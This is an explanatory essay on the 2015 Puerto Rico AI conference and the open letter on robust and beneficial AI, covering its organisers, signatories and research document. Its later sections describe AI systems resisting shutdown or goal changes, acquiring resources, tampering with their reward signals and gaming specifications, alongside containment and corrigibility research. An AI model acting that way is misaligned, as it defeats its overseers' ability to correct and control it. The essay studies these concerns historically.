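# The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the open letter on robust and beneficial AI

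## The meeting, the letter and the people behind them

Over the first weekend of January 2015, between seventy and eighty people met privately in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit less than a year old, hosted the meeting. On 11 January, six days after it ended, FLI released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), whose signatories asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial".

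A longer paper, the research document, accompanied the letter and gave examples of the work its drafters wanted. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote its first draft with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and the physicist Max Tegmark. In the research document, "robust" means that an AI system reliably does what its makers want.

That property matters for very different kinds of machine. Near-term topics involve systems that exist or that people expect soon, and include lost jobs, liability when a driverless car crashes, privacy, autonomous weapons and unreliable software. Long-term concerns are about AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, including the worry that people would lose control of it. Much of the later argument about the letter is about whether a given signatory was thinking of driverless cars or of the loss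 of human control.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes all five of FLI's founders. Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to several groups working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Tegmark was a professor of physics at MIT. Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist, Viktoriya Krakovna a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark a researcher in developmental psychology at Boston University. None of the five was an established AI researcher, though Krakovna's field was the closest to machine learning.

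The founders launched the institute on 24 May 2014 in an MIT lecture hall, with a panel discussion moderated by the actor Alan Alda. The panel covered more than AI. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists the speakers' subjects as synthetic biology, personal genetics, economic disparity, near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and, from Tallinn, "long-term AI and singularity scenarios". The institute's stated mission was also broad, and included "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", as quoted in CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Tallinn had founded CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astrophysicist Martin Rees. When the letter came out, CIO Australia's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines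 sensibly* still described FLI as volunteer-run.

### Why the subject was awkward in 2014

A few weeks after the launch, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. The title refers to AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that such a system might end the human species and could arrive abruptly through an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in ability that would follow if AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing and wrote in the 1960s about a machine able to design better machines.

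The book's best-known admirers came from outside the field. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, recorded that Stephen Hawking had echoed its warning and that Elon Musk had promoted it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". People who built AI systems were mostly unimpressed. By Khatchadourian's account, many prominent researchers thought Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from moral problems the technology already posed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". (Etzioni signed the letter all the same.)

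Part of the resistance was disagreement about timing. AI systems of the day could barely guide a robot through a door, and Etzioni held that nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within five or ten years. The subject also had a bad reputation, and deserved it. After the field's early promises failed, funding dried up in the "AI winters", and researchers retreated to narrow problems such as vision and speech. Speculation about thinking machines was left to novelists, futurists and transhumanists, who hoped to remake human beings through technology. Bostrom himself had started out in the transhumanist movement. An academic who took up the question risked looking like one of these people. Bostrom thought this explained much of the lack of serious work, telling Khatchadourian that academics "don't want to be conflated with flaky, crackpot type of things". He had a stake in this explanation,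 because it makes his critics look timid when they may just have thought he was wrong.

Press coverage made matters worse. Bostrom's argument requires only a very capable machine pursuing a badly specified goal, not a conscious or malicious one. But Markoff (2015) opened his *New York Times* article, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, with movie robots, and summed up the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as being about self-aware machines out to harm the human race. A researcher who voiced a careful version of the worry could expect the press to associate it with the Terminator.

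### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field had already tried once to deal with the question. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had been friendly with Good, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He thought Good's scenario was worth examining even if his colleagues found it crazy or improbable. In 2008 he convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. Its 25 members were well-known researchers, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich and Etzioni.

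The panel worked in three groups covering long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, members met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009; *The New York Times* gave 25 February.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The chairs also noted that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing. Still, panelists felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be worthwhile. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence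 explosion" properly, so that researchers could estimate its likelihood. These proposals were close to what the letter's signatories would ask for six years later.

The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, who chaired the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent certainty of being safe for fifty years felt to him like hubris. He had been bolder in 2009, when he told a fellow computer scientist that machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. The computer scientist described their conversation in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Selman remembered the general mood differently, describing it to Khatchadourian as "This is interesting, but it's all academic."

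The panel had hoped to calm the public, but The New York Times ran its account on the front page under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). According to the article, the researchers generally discounted superintelligence and worried more about criminals, jobs and robots that kill, and Horvitz compared the excitement over superhuman machines to belief in the Rapture. The blogger at Computational Complexity, who knew several of the panelists and thought them reasonable people, said that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Coverage like this might have made other researchers prefer to leave the topic alone.

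Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a new long-running study at Stanford back to the panel.

By then deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn patterns from very large amounts of data, had brought sudden gains in recognising speech and images. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panel members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed it mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear, after more than fifty years of trying. He added that researchers had no consensus on what to do about it. Selman's account is useful because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, but he was also helping to organise the new meeting and so had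 some stake in showing that opinion had changed.

### San Juan, 2–5 January 2015

FLI called its conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Guests arrived on the evening of Friday 2 January and left after lunch on Monday. The sessions covered economics, the prospects for human-level AI, the intelligence explosion and law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations.

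Accounts of attendance differ, with some giving roughly 70 people and others about 80. The caption of FLI's group photograph lists 79 names, including Aguirre, who took the picture and was later edited in by someone who appears next to him. The biography booklet is a less exact guide because it includes at least five people who are missing from the photograph, among them the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They may have stayed out of the photograph or not attended the conference.

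The guests were an unusual mix. They included all three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier, and both founders of the AI start-up Vicarious. Dietterich was there as president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi as president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Other AI researchers included Russell, Selman, Mitchell, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robin Hanson attended, as did the law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and Musk.

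The conference also included people who already worked on long-term concerns. Bostrom brought colleagues from his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky came with others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI, earlier called the Singularity Institute, had been publishing on the dangers of AI since the 2000s. At least ten people came from those two institutes and at least ten from Google, including DeepMind, according to a count from the caption, the biographies and the affiliations on the letter. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that these people were not usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks.

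FLI did not admit journalists and announced that the Chatham House rule would apply. That rule usually lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter and barred sharing anyone's talks or statements without that person's permission. FLI said it wanted candid discussion, and the coverage of 2009 makes the restriction understandable. However, the rule also made it harder for outsiders to find out what happened in the room. Most speakers posted their talks, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), but slides don't record the arguments that followed. Much of what outsiders know about those arguments comes from participants' recollections, and the participants most eager to recall the meeting in public have tended to be those who thought it a success.

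### The letter and its signatures

Conference participants received the letter before its public release. In a note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015), one guest mentions that the organisers had "circulated" it at the conference. The release date of 11 January comes from a notice published that day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduced the full text and reported over 70 signatures from AI scientists and AI safety researchers.

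The number of signatories then rose quickly. CIO Australia soon reported more than 1,000. AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and its editor put the total at nearly 7,000 by press time. The text on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter gives the total as over 8,000, while a counter above it shows 11,251. The page is dated 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter came out. FLI's conference page also has an October 2015 date, so these are probably the dates when the pages were posted or moved.

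The signature totals are a weak guide to opinion among AI researchers, because by the time *AI Magazine* went to press, people were signing as filmmakers, teachers, artists and health-care professionals. The early names are more informative. At least eight of the 25 members of the 2008–09 panel signed, including both chairs and Etzioni.

People could also sign the letter without attending the conference. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the main figures in deep learning, all signed near the top of the list, but none of them appears in the photograph or the booklet. The same is true of Etzioni, Horvitz and Google's Peter Norvig, although Horvitz and Norvig sat on the organising committee. The three days of conversation in San Juan probably did not persuade these people to sign.

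The conference and letter could be described as a respectability move, meaning an action that makes it safer for researchers' reputations to support a subject publicly. A public list of signatories headed by Russell and the president of AAAI could plausibly have that effect on a subject with a reputation for cranks. But the label may not fit if researchers had already changed their minds because machines had begun to recognize images and speech. In that case, they might have signed something similar whoever drafted it, with no great risk to their standing.

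A related idea is common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In 2014 a researcher who privately thought long-term concerns were worth studying had no easy way to tell how many colleagues agreed. A published list of names removes some of that uncertainty for everyone at once. How much it removes depends on the letter's wording, which determines what the signatories agreed to.

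## What the letter and its research document said

The letter has about 450 words in four paragraphs, and most of the text is background. Nearly all of this background is also in the introduction to the research document, which is eight pages long, not counting references. The letter mainly adds a recommendation, a pointer to the document and a one-sentence summary.

### The letter, paragraph by paragraph

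The letter's first paragraph, as it appears on the Future of Life Institute's website, is a short history of the field that few AI researchers in 2015 would have disputed. The drafters write that for about the past twenty years, AI research has concentrated on building intelligent agents, systems that perceive an environment and act in it. They define intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences", without reference to consciousness or comparison with people. They then list successes in speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering.

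The letter's second paragraph says that once a technique leaves the laboratory and starts to earn money, even a small improvement can be worth a great deal, so companies pay for more research. It asserts a "broad consensus" that AI research "is progressing steadily" and that its effect on society will probably grow. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's own announcement, published the same day, was less cautious and described "rapid progress". Much of the paragraph is about benefits. It argues that everything civilization offers comes from human intelligence, so tools that magnify it might even help to end disease and poverty. It mentions dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and gives no example.

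The recommendation comes in the third paragraph. The drafters write that because AI is progressing, researchers should now work on its benefit to society as well as its capability. They cite the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a precedent and call such work a significant expansion of a field that had "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". This is as close as the letter comes to criticising AI researchers, and it gave anyone who thought that scientists should build tools and leave their use to others a reason not to sign. The drafters then recommend more research to ensure that "increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

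The letter explains "robust and beneficial" with the statement that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". In the research document, that explanation applies only to "robust", and "beneficial" means beneficial to society. The explanation is loose because the drafters don't define "we". An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its owner wants and still be a disaster for everyone else.

The rest of the third paragraph refers readers to the attached document, which "gives many examples", and describes the research as interdisciplinary. The research ranges from economics and law to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification. In the one-sentence fourth paragraph, the signatories say that such research is important and timely and that people can start on it today.

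### What a signatory agreed to

The letter leaves out almost every specific concern about AI, near-term as well as long-term. The words "superintelligence", "human-level", "extinction", "risk", "danger" and "safety" do not appear in it. "Long-term" appears once, in the title of the AAAI panel, and "control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering. The letter also contains nothing about lost jobs, privacy or weapons, and it mentions driverless vehicles only as a success.

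Signatories of the letter agreed that AI was progressing and would matter more, that its benefits could be very large, that research on securing those benefits and avoiding pitfalls was important, and that useful work could begin immediately. Signing did not commit them to a date for human-level AI, or even to the view that it was possible. They did not call for laws or slower development, or promise to do any of the research themselves. The letter doesn't specify how much research there should be or who should pay for it.

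How far signing the letter meant endorsing the research document depends on the letter's description of the document as giving examples of research directions "that can help maximize the societal benefit of AI". Someone could approve of the list while thinking several of the examples poor, and the document's executive summary warns that the list is not exhaustive. But a researcher who thought all the long-term work worthless would have been signing a sentence that calls it potentially helpful. The most natural reading is that signatories accepted the document as a reasonable collection of suggestions without vouching for each one, though their private beliefs may have differed.

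The version of the Future of Life Institute's research document printed in *AI Magazine* in winter 2015 has a new sentence describing the letter's signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here". A later copy from the institute repeats it. The letter itself is a call for a kind of research, with the priorities mentioned as examples, so the new sentence somewhat overstates what the signatories endorsed.

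Other people treated the two texts as one. An Agence France-Presse report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), listed "losing control of AI systems" among the concerns in the letter, but the phrase does not appear there. Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that the letter "cites several MIRI papers". The letter cites no papers, although the research document cites many. Anyone who relied on such summaries could have thought that the signatories had signed something much more definite than the letter.

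### The research document and its near-term part

Many people helped Russell, Dewey and Tegmark with the document. In the version dated 23 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute credits "major input" from Janos Kramar, an FLI researcher, and Richard Mallah, who worked at a software company. It also thanks seventeen people by name for feedback, including Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the sceptical AAAI panel; Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI; Dietterich; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; and Heather Roff, a specialist in autonomous weapons. Comments from such a varied group made the document unlikely to read like Bostrom's book.

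The section "Short-term Research Priorities" begins with economics. The drafters ask which jobs machines will take first and what will happen to wages. They worry that the resulting inequality may follow lines of race, class and gender. They suggest research on a basic income, and on groups that have not needed to work, from aristocrats in antiquity to present-day citizens of Qatar, to find out why some of them flourish. They also doubt whether GDP measures the effects of automation properly.

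The drafters then turn to law and ethics. They write that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the carmakers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They also ask how such a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage. The drafters take no side on autonomous weapons, but ask whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could enforce a ban, and whether the weapons might start "accidental" wars. Another question is how surveillance by AI would affect the right to privacy.

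The third topic, computer science, takes up more of the near-term part than the other two together. Here the drafters cite a 1994 warning by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will not accept autonomous agents unless someone has a credible way of making them safe. The citation was well chosen because it showed that Etzioni, by 2015 a critic of Bostrom, had treated AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem twenty years earlier.

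### Verification, validity, security and control

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides the technical research into four kinds, by how a system can fail, and uses the same four headings in the same order in its long-term part.

| Heading | Question | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a driverless car's software meets its specification | Proving things about systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
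| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Writing specifications without harmful loopholes | Giving powerful systems human values |
| Security | How can we stop outsiders from manipulating the system? | Protecting AI systems from hackers | Building "containers" for AI systems that may misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Passing control between a car and its driver | Designing systems that do not resist being shut down |

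Verification starts from a mathematical specification. The document's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers had proved that it meets such a specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes. AI is harder to verify than ordinary software because a robot works in surroundings its designers know only partly, and a learning system's behavior depends on what it has learned. Existing mathematical guarantees for learning systems mostly covered unrealistically simple cases, and even these required enormous amounts of data.

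Self-improving systems raise another difficulty. Suppose that a machine accepts only what it can prove within some formal system of logic, and is considering replacing itself with a better machine that uses the same logic. One way to approve the successor would be to prove that whatever it proves is true. Such a proof would also establish that their shared logic is consistent, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot approve an equally powerful successor in this way. The document leaves open whether the problem can be overcome and whether other methods of verification would run into it too. MIRI's researchers had been working on it, and the document cites one of their reports.

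On near-term security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" deals mainly with keeping intruders out of AI systems. Its long-term security section adds that if researchers fail to solve the problems of validity and control, they may also have to protect people from the system itself by confining it.

Of the four research areas, control differs most between the near-term and long-term sections. The near-term section covers how to keep people in charge of vehicles and weapons, and when a car should return control to its driver. The long-term section covers machines that would have a reason to resist human control. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death or wish for freedom, because it can't complete the task once it is off. For similar reasons, it will tend to resist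 changes to its goals and to acquire resources, since information, security and freedom of action are useful for many different tasks. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls systems that don't behave this way "corrigible" and describes research on them as both feasible and useful.

### From the cleaning robot to human values

The clearest link between the two parts is an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dirt container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back on it, and repeats this indefinitely.

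If the floor has an amount of dirt *D*, a robot that cleans it once scores *D*. A robot that then dumps and collects the same dirt *n* more times scores (*n* + 1)*D*, though the floor ends up no cleaner. If *n* is unlimited, so is the score, and repeated dumping can outscore any strategy that never dumps dirt.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world, or if the system satisfies ψ but people dislike the result. For example, a cleaning robot may perfectly meet a requirement to collect dirt when the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. Verification would not catch this mistake. The document adds that nobody can simply prove a requirement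 to be the right one, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

A badly specified requirement hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, because the owner sees the dirt and the programmer changes the requirement. In the long-term part, the drafters consider systems that act "autonomously and powerfully across many domains", for which no programmer could list everything people care about. They use the law as an example. Writing an entire body of law as a mathematical goal was far beyond anyone's ability, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because legislators expect people to interpret their words flexibly.

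Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain a numerical reward, makes the problem worse. The drafters expected an effect like Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A sufficiently capable system might manipulate its reward signal directly. For the vacuum cleaner, this would mean tampering with the dirt sensor instead of cleaning.

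As one remedy, the drafters suggest having the system learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998, a machine watches someone act and infers the preferences that would explain the behaviour. A robot that watched a person sweep a floor might infer that the person wanted the floor clean, since they didn't tip the dirt back out and sweep again. The drafters say only that the approach "may" be viable. People also make mistakes and act out of habit, which makes their preferences hard to infer.

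The vacuum cleaner example is a good argument for treating the document's short-term and long-term parts as one subject, because the underlying error is the same in both. It is a weaker argument for urgency. The vacuum cleaner is harmless because its owner can switch it off, so the serious version depends on the further claims about control, and on somebody building a system capable enough for those claims to apply. A researcher could accept everything in the document about the vacuum cleaner and still think the long-term part premature.

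### How the drafters softened the long-term part

The long-term part opens by noting that some researchers have long hoped to build systems that learn as broadly as people do and "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". The drafters write that additional research is worthwhile now if success in the foreseeable future has "a non-negligible probability". They make this claim without predicting success, so even someone who puts the probability at zero can agree with it.

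The document then defends the "if" by saying that "few would argue with great confidence that the probability is negligible". To reject this, a sceptic would have to be very sure that the probability is negligible. As evidence against such confidence, the document cites two eminent scientists who dismissed things too soon. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. These examples are selective, because the document leaves out AI researchers' long record of promising too much. The omission would be serious in a forecast, but the document needed to show only that confident dismissals can be wrong, and two cases are enough for that.

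The research document also makes a comparison with home insurance. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, because a small probability of a very large loss can justify a modest payment. Roughly, a policy is worth buying if *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of the loss, *L* is its size and *c* is the cost of the policy. For research, the test becomes *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that work done now would prevent the loss. An insurer can estimate *p* from records of past fires, and *q* is close to one because the policy nearly always pays. For advanced AI in 2015, nobody had a good estimate of either. A sceptic could accept the case for insurance and still object that research on machines nobody knows how to build would be wasted. The document's best answer is that its lists overlap, because better verification would be useful whatever happened in the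 long run.

The comparison also implies the size of the loss, which the drafters avoid stating. For a homeowner, a house burning down is a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the long-term part, the drafters' own terms for the harms are "undesired consequences" and "undesirable behaviors".

Superintelligence first appears in the research document's last passage before the conclusion, where the drafters mostly quote other people. They quote the AAAI panel's report of "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", along with its view that more research would still be valuable. Including the scepticism was both fair and shrewd, because it showed doubters that people like them had already supported such research. But the drafters used an ellipsis after "intelligence explosion" to cut the part where the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, also reported scepticism about a "singularity"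 and about a large-scale loss of control. That was an important omission in a passage about keeping control of AI. The drafters can hardly have been trying to mislead the chairs, who had both given feedback on the document.

The second quotation, from Horvitz's paper on the Stanford study, contains the document's only reference to AI that might "threaten humanity". Horvitz wrote much of the passage as questions, asking whether such outcomes are possible and how they might arise. The drafters then recommend research that could "extend or critique" the approaches of groups such as MIRI, so critics of MIRI's work could also apply.

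Some of the long-term part is less guarded. The drafters write without qualification that if people want to switch off or repurpose a system that works out how best to complete its task, the system "would rationally avoid these changes". They also cite researchers at MIRI, the people mainstream researchers found hardest to take seriously. Six of the roughly 95 references are technical reports that MIRI published itself, including *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

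The drafters also gave the long-term concerns plenty of space. By a rough count, the 23 January version of the research document has about 2,450 words in its near-term part and 1,950 in its long-term part. The near-term part is longer because it has sections on economics and law, which the long-term part lacks. On technical research, the long-term part is longer, at about 1,950 words to 1,450. If the drafters muted the long-term concerns, they did it by keeping them out of the letter, putting them second in the document and describing them more blandly. The near-term part mentions lawsuits, unemployment and accidental wars, and a reader who stopped after four pages would have seen all of these and nothing from the long-term part.

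*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is a much longer guide that FLI compiled for potential applicants for its research grants. It has the same structure and much of the same text as the document attached to the letter, including the insurance comparison, but its additions have a tone that is almost absent from the shorter document. Straight after the insurance comparison, an added section describes general AI and superintelligence as "a very real possibility". It likens humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which will survive only if people value their existence more than whatever they could gain by eliminating them. Later sections cover "psychological containment", tripwires and ways to detect an intent to deceive. The compilers also thank Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal book".

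### What early signatories could have read

The 23 January version came out twelve days after the letter, when thousands of people had already signed it. Several reports from those twelve days allow a rough reconstruction of what the earlier version contained.

On 11 January CSER summarised the priorities as law, ethics and economics together with computer science "for robust AI that is aligned with human interests". These are the three near-term topics, and the version of 23 January also ends with the last words of that quotation. The Agence France-Presse report a day later referred to systems that "no longer align with human wishes". This wording is very close to the passage from Horvitz's paper, so the research document probably already quoted that passage. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor and early signatory, mentioned both short-term and long-term priorities in *Artificial intelligence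 should benefit society not create threats*, published in The Conversation the same month. The most exact description is in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, which gives the number of signatures as of 18 January. It describes a 12-page document with the four technical headings, and its quotations and page numbers match the later version.

The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), dated 14 January, presents the letter's last sentence as the end of the research document. An earlier version of the document may have ended that way, but a mix-up is more likely, since the article also misquotes the letter in small ways, such as "liable" for "likely".

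The research document's wording may have changed between drafts. FLI's guide for grant applicants calls the reliable generalisation of concepts "an area we highlighted for short-term validity research", but its short-term validity section doesn't discuss the topic, so the sentence looks like a leftover from an older draft. The guide also warns that building powerful AI without understanding the foundations of reasoning would mean "risking the collapse of shaky foundations". In the 23 January version, the same paragraph says instead that solving these problems may make very capable systems more reliable. The drafters may have toned down the older text, or the guide's compilers may have sharpened it.

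The changes made between January and the *AI Magazine* printing don't make the long-term part milder. The drafters added that Rutherford had made his remark less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They also explained more fully that a literal version of the law would fail because the people who interpret laws presumably share background values that a machine may lack. In the section on weapons, they asked whether oppressors and terrorists would favour autonomous ones. The largest change is in the conclusion, where they report that their agenda has been called "anti-AI" and "vigorously contest" the description.

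It is harder to establish what people read before 11 January. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the research priorities as a result of the conference. But the research document's reference list cites a website accessed on 27 November 2014, five weeks before the guests reached San Juan. The drafters probably brought a text with them and revised it in response to comments. The seventeen people thanked by name must have seen some version of it by 23 January. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni are not among them, although the list ends with "many others". Anyone who signed after the public release and opened the attachment would almost certainly have found the long-term part in it.

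## The organisers' case for seeking agreement on research

In 2014, public discussion of advanced AI was largely an argument about how frightened people should be. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wanted the Puerto Rico meeting to move the conversation "from worrying to working", as he explained in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). He hoped that researchers would stop "bickering about how worried to be" and agree on projects they could begin immediately. He wrote this more than two years later, when he considered the meeting a success, so he may have remembered the plan as clearer than it was. But he had made a similar point soon after the letter came out, when he told readers of the website Edge in *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) that what people do about AI is a more interesting question than what they think about it.

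This approach works because people can favour the same action while disagreeing about how much it matters, as the research document's comparison with home insurance helps to show. Suppose the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that research would prevent it (*q* × *L* in the insurance test) is 1,000 units. A worried researcher who puts the probability of disaster, *p*, at 10 per cent would pay up to 100 units for the research, and a sceptic who puts it at half a per cent would pay up to 5. If the research costs 1 unit, both want it and they needn't settle who is right about *p*. If it costs 50, only the worried researcher wants it, and they have to go back to arguing about *p*.

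Tegmark also wanted to make AI safety research mainstream, which the book describes as a key goal. In Wiblin and Harris's 80,000 Hours podcast interview (2022), he recalled complaining that people didn't take AI safety seriously and that it needed to be more mainstream. He then made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix, and he gave this as the reason for holding the conference. (He dated the resolution to January 2015, but the book's date of January 2014 must be right, because the conference began on 2 January 2015.)

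Tegmark was not a neutral chairman, because he hoped to change the minds of sceptics who came to San Juan to discuss research. In *Life 3.0* he recalls regarding most AI researchers in Puerto Rico with "a combination of respect and fear", as people whom he and his worried colleagues "felt we needed to persuade". That aim fits awkwardly with simply looking for common ground, but the two are compatible, since agreeing on research might be a good first step in persuading someone.

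Other organisers described the purpose differently. Viktoriya Krakovna, another of FLI's founders, was alarmed that the press had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. A few days after the letter's release, she told the journalist Erik Sofge that FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines. Sofge was writing *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for Popular Science. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting and contributed to both texts, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm public hysteria and raise near-term concerns. He accepted that a person could worry about an AI takeover, but said that for researchers like him it was "not that big of a worry".

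Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER and a supporter outside the Future of Life Institute, tried to connect the near-term and long-term aims. He wrote on the institute's website that human-level AI was probably decades away and possibly centuries. He argued that people would need that time and could use it to learn to understand and control the systems they already had. On this view, researchers who work on making today's software predictable are preparing for advanced AI, whether or not they believe in it. The argument is plausible for subjects such as verification, but it is weaker if advanced systems turn out to need methods that nobody can develop on present-day machines.

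### How the organisers built the meeting

The mild tone dated from the founding of the institute. By Tegmark's account, Meia Chita-Tegmark insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". The founders then spent much of 2014 on the conference. They collected ideas for AI safety research, asked people in the field for comments and, with help from Russell and several volunteers, condensed the list into a draft paper for the guests to discuss in San Juan. Tegmark writes that they improved and finished it with the participants' suggestions.

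FLI's founders did not present themselves as the meeting's scientific leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute's conference page, the scientific organising committee had eleven members:

- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09
- Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard textbook
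- Francesca Rossi of Padua, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London
- Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist
- Max Tegmark

Nine of the committee's eleven members came from AI. None came from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER, and the committee did not include Jaan Tallinn, who was paying for part of the meeting. A separate group of local organisers included Tegmark, Krakovna, Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, along with Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, who had worked on the research document. Tegmark was the only person in both groups.

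The committee included researchers who took the long-term danger of AI seriously. Three of them, Russell, Legg and Shanahan, are profiled in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post in which the blogger Scott Alexander collected statements by such researchers. Russell had written that more capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems". Legg had said in an interview that he expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and Shanahan was about to publish a book on the technological singularity. Unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky, all three were known for building or studying AI systems. FLI's page doesn't explain how it chose the committee, but its membership probably meant that hesitant researchers received an invitation backed by colleagues instead of by a physicist and his friends.

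Tegmark describes recruiting guests by calling a great many AI researchers to build up "a critical mass of participants" who would draw in the rest. His account is the clearest statement by an organiser that some people would come only if others did.

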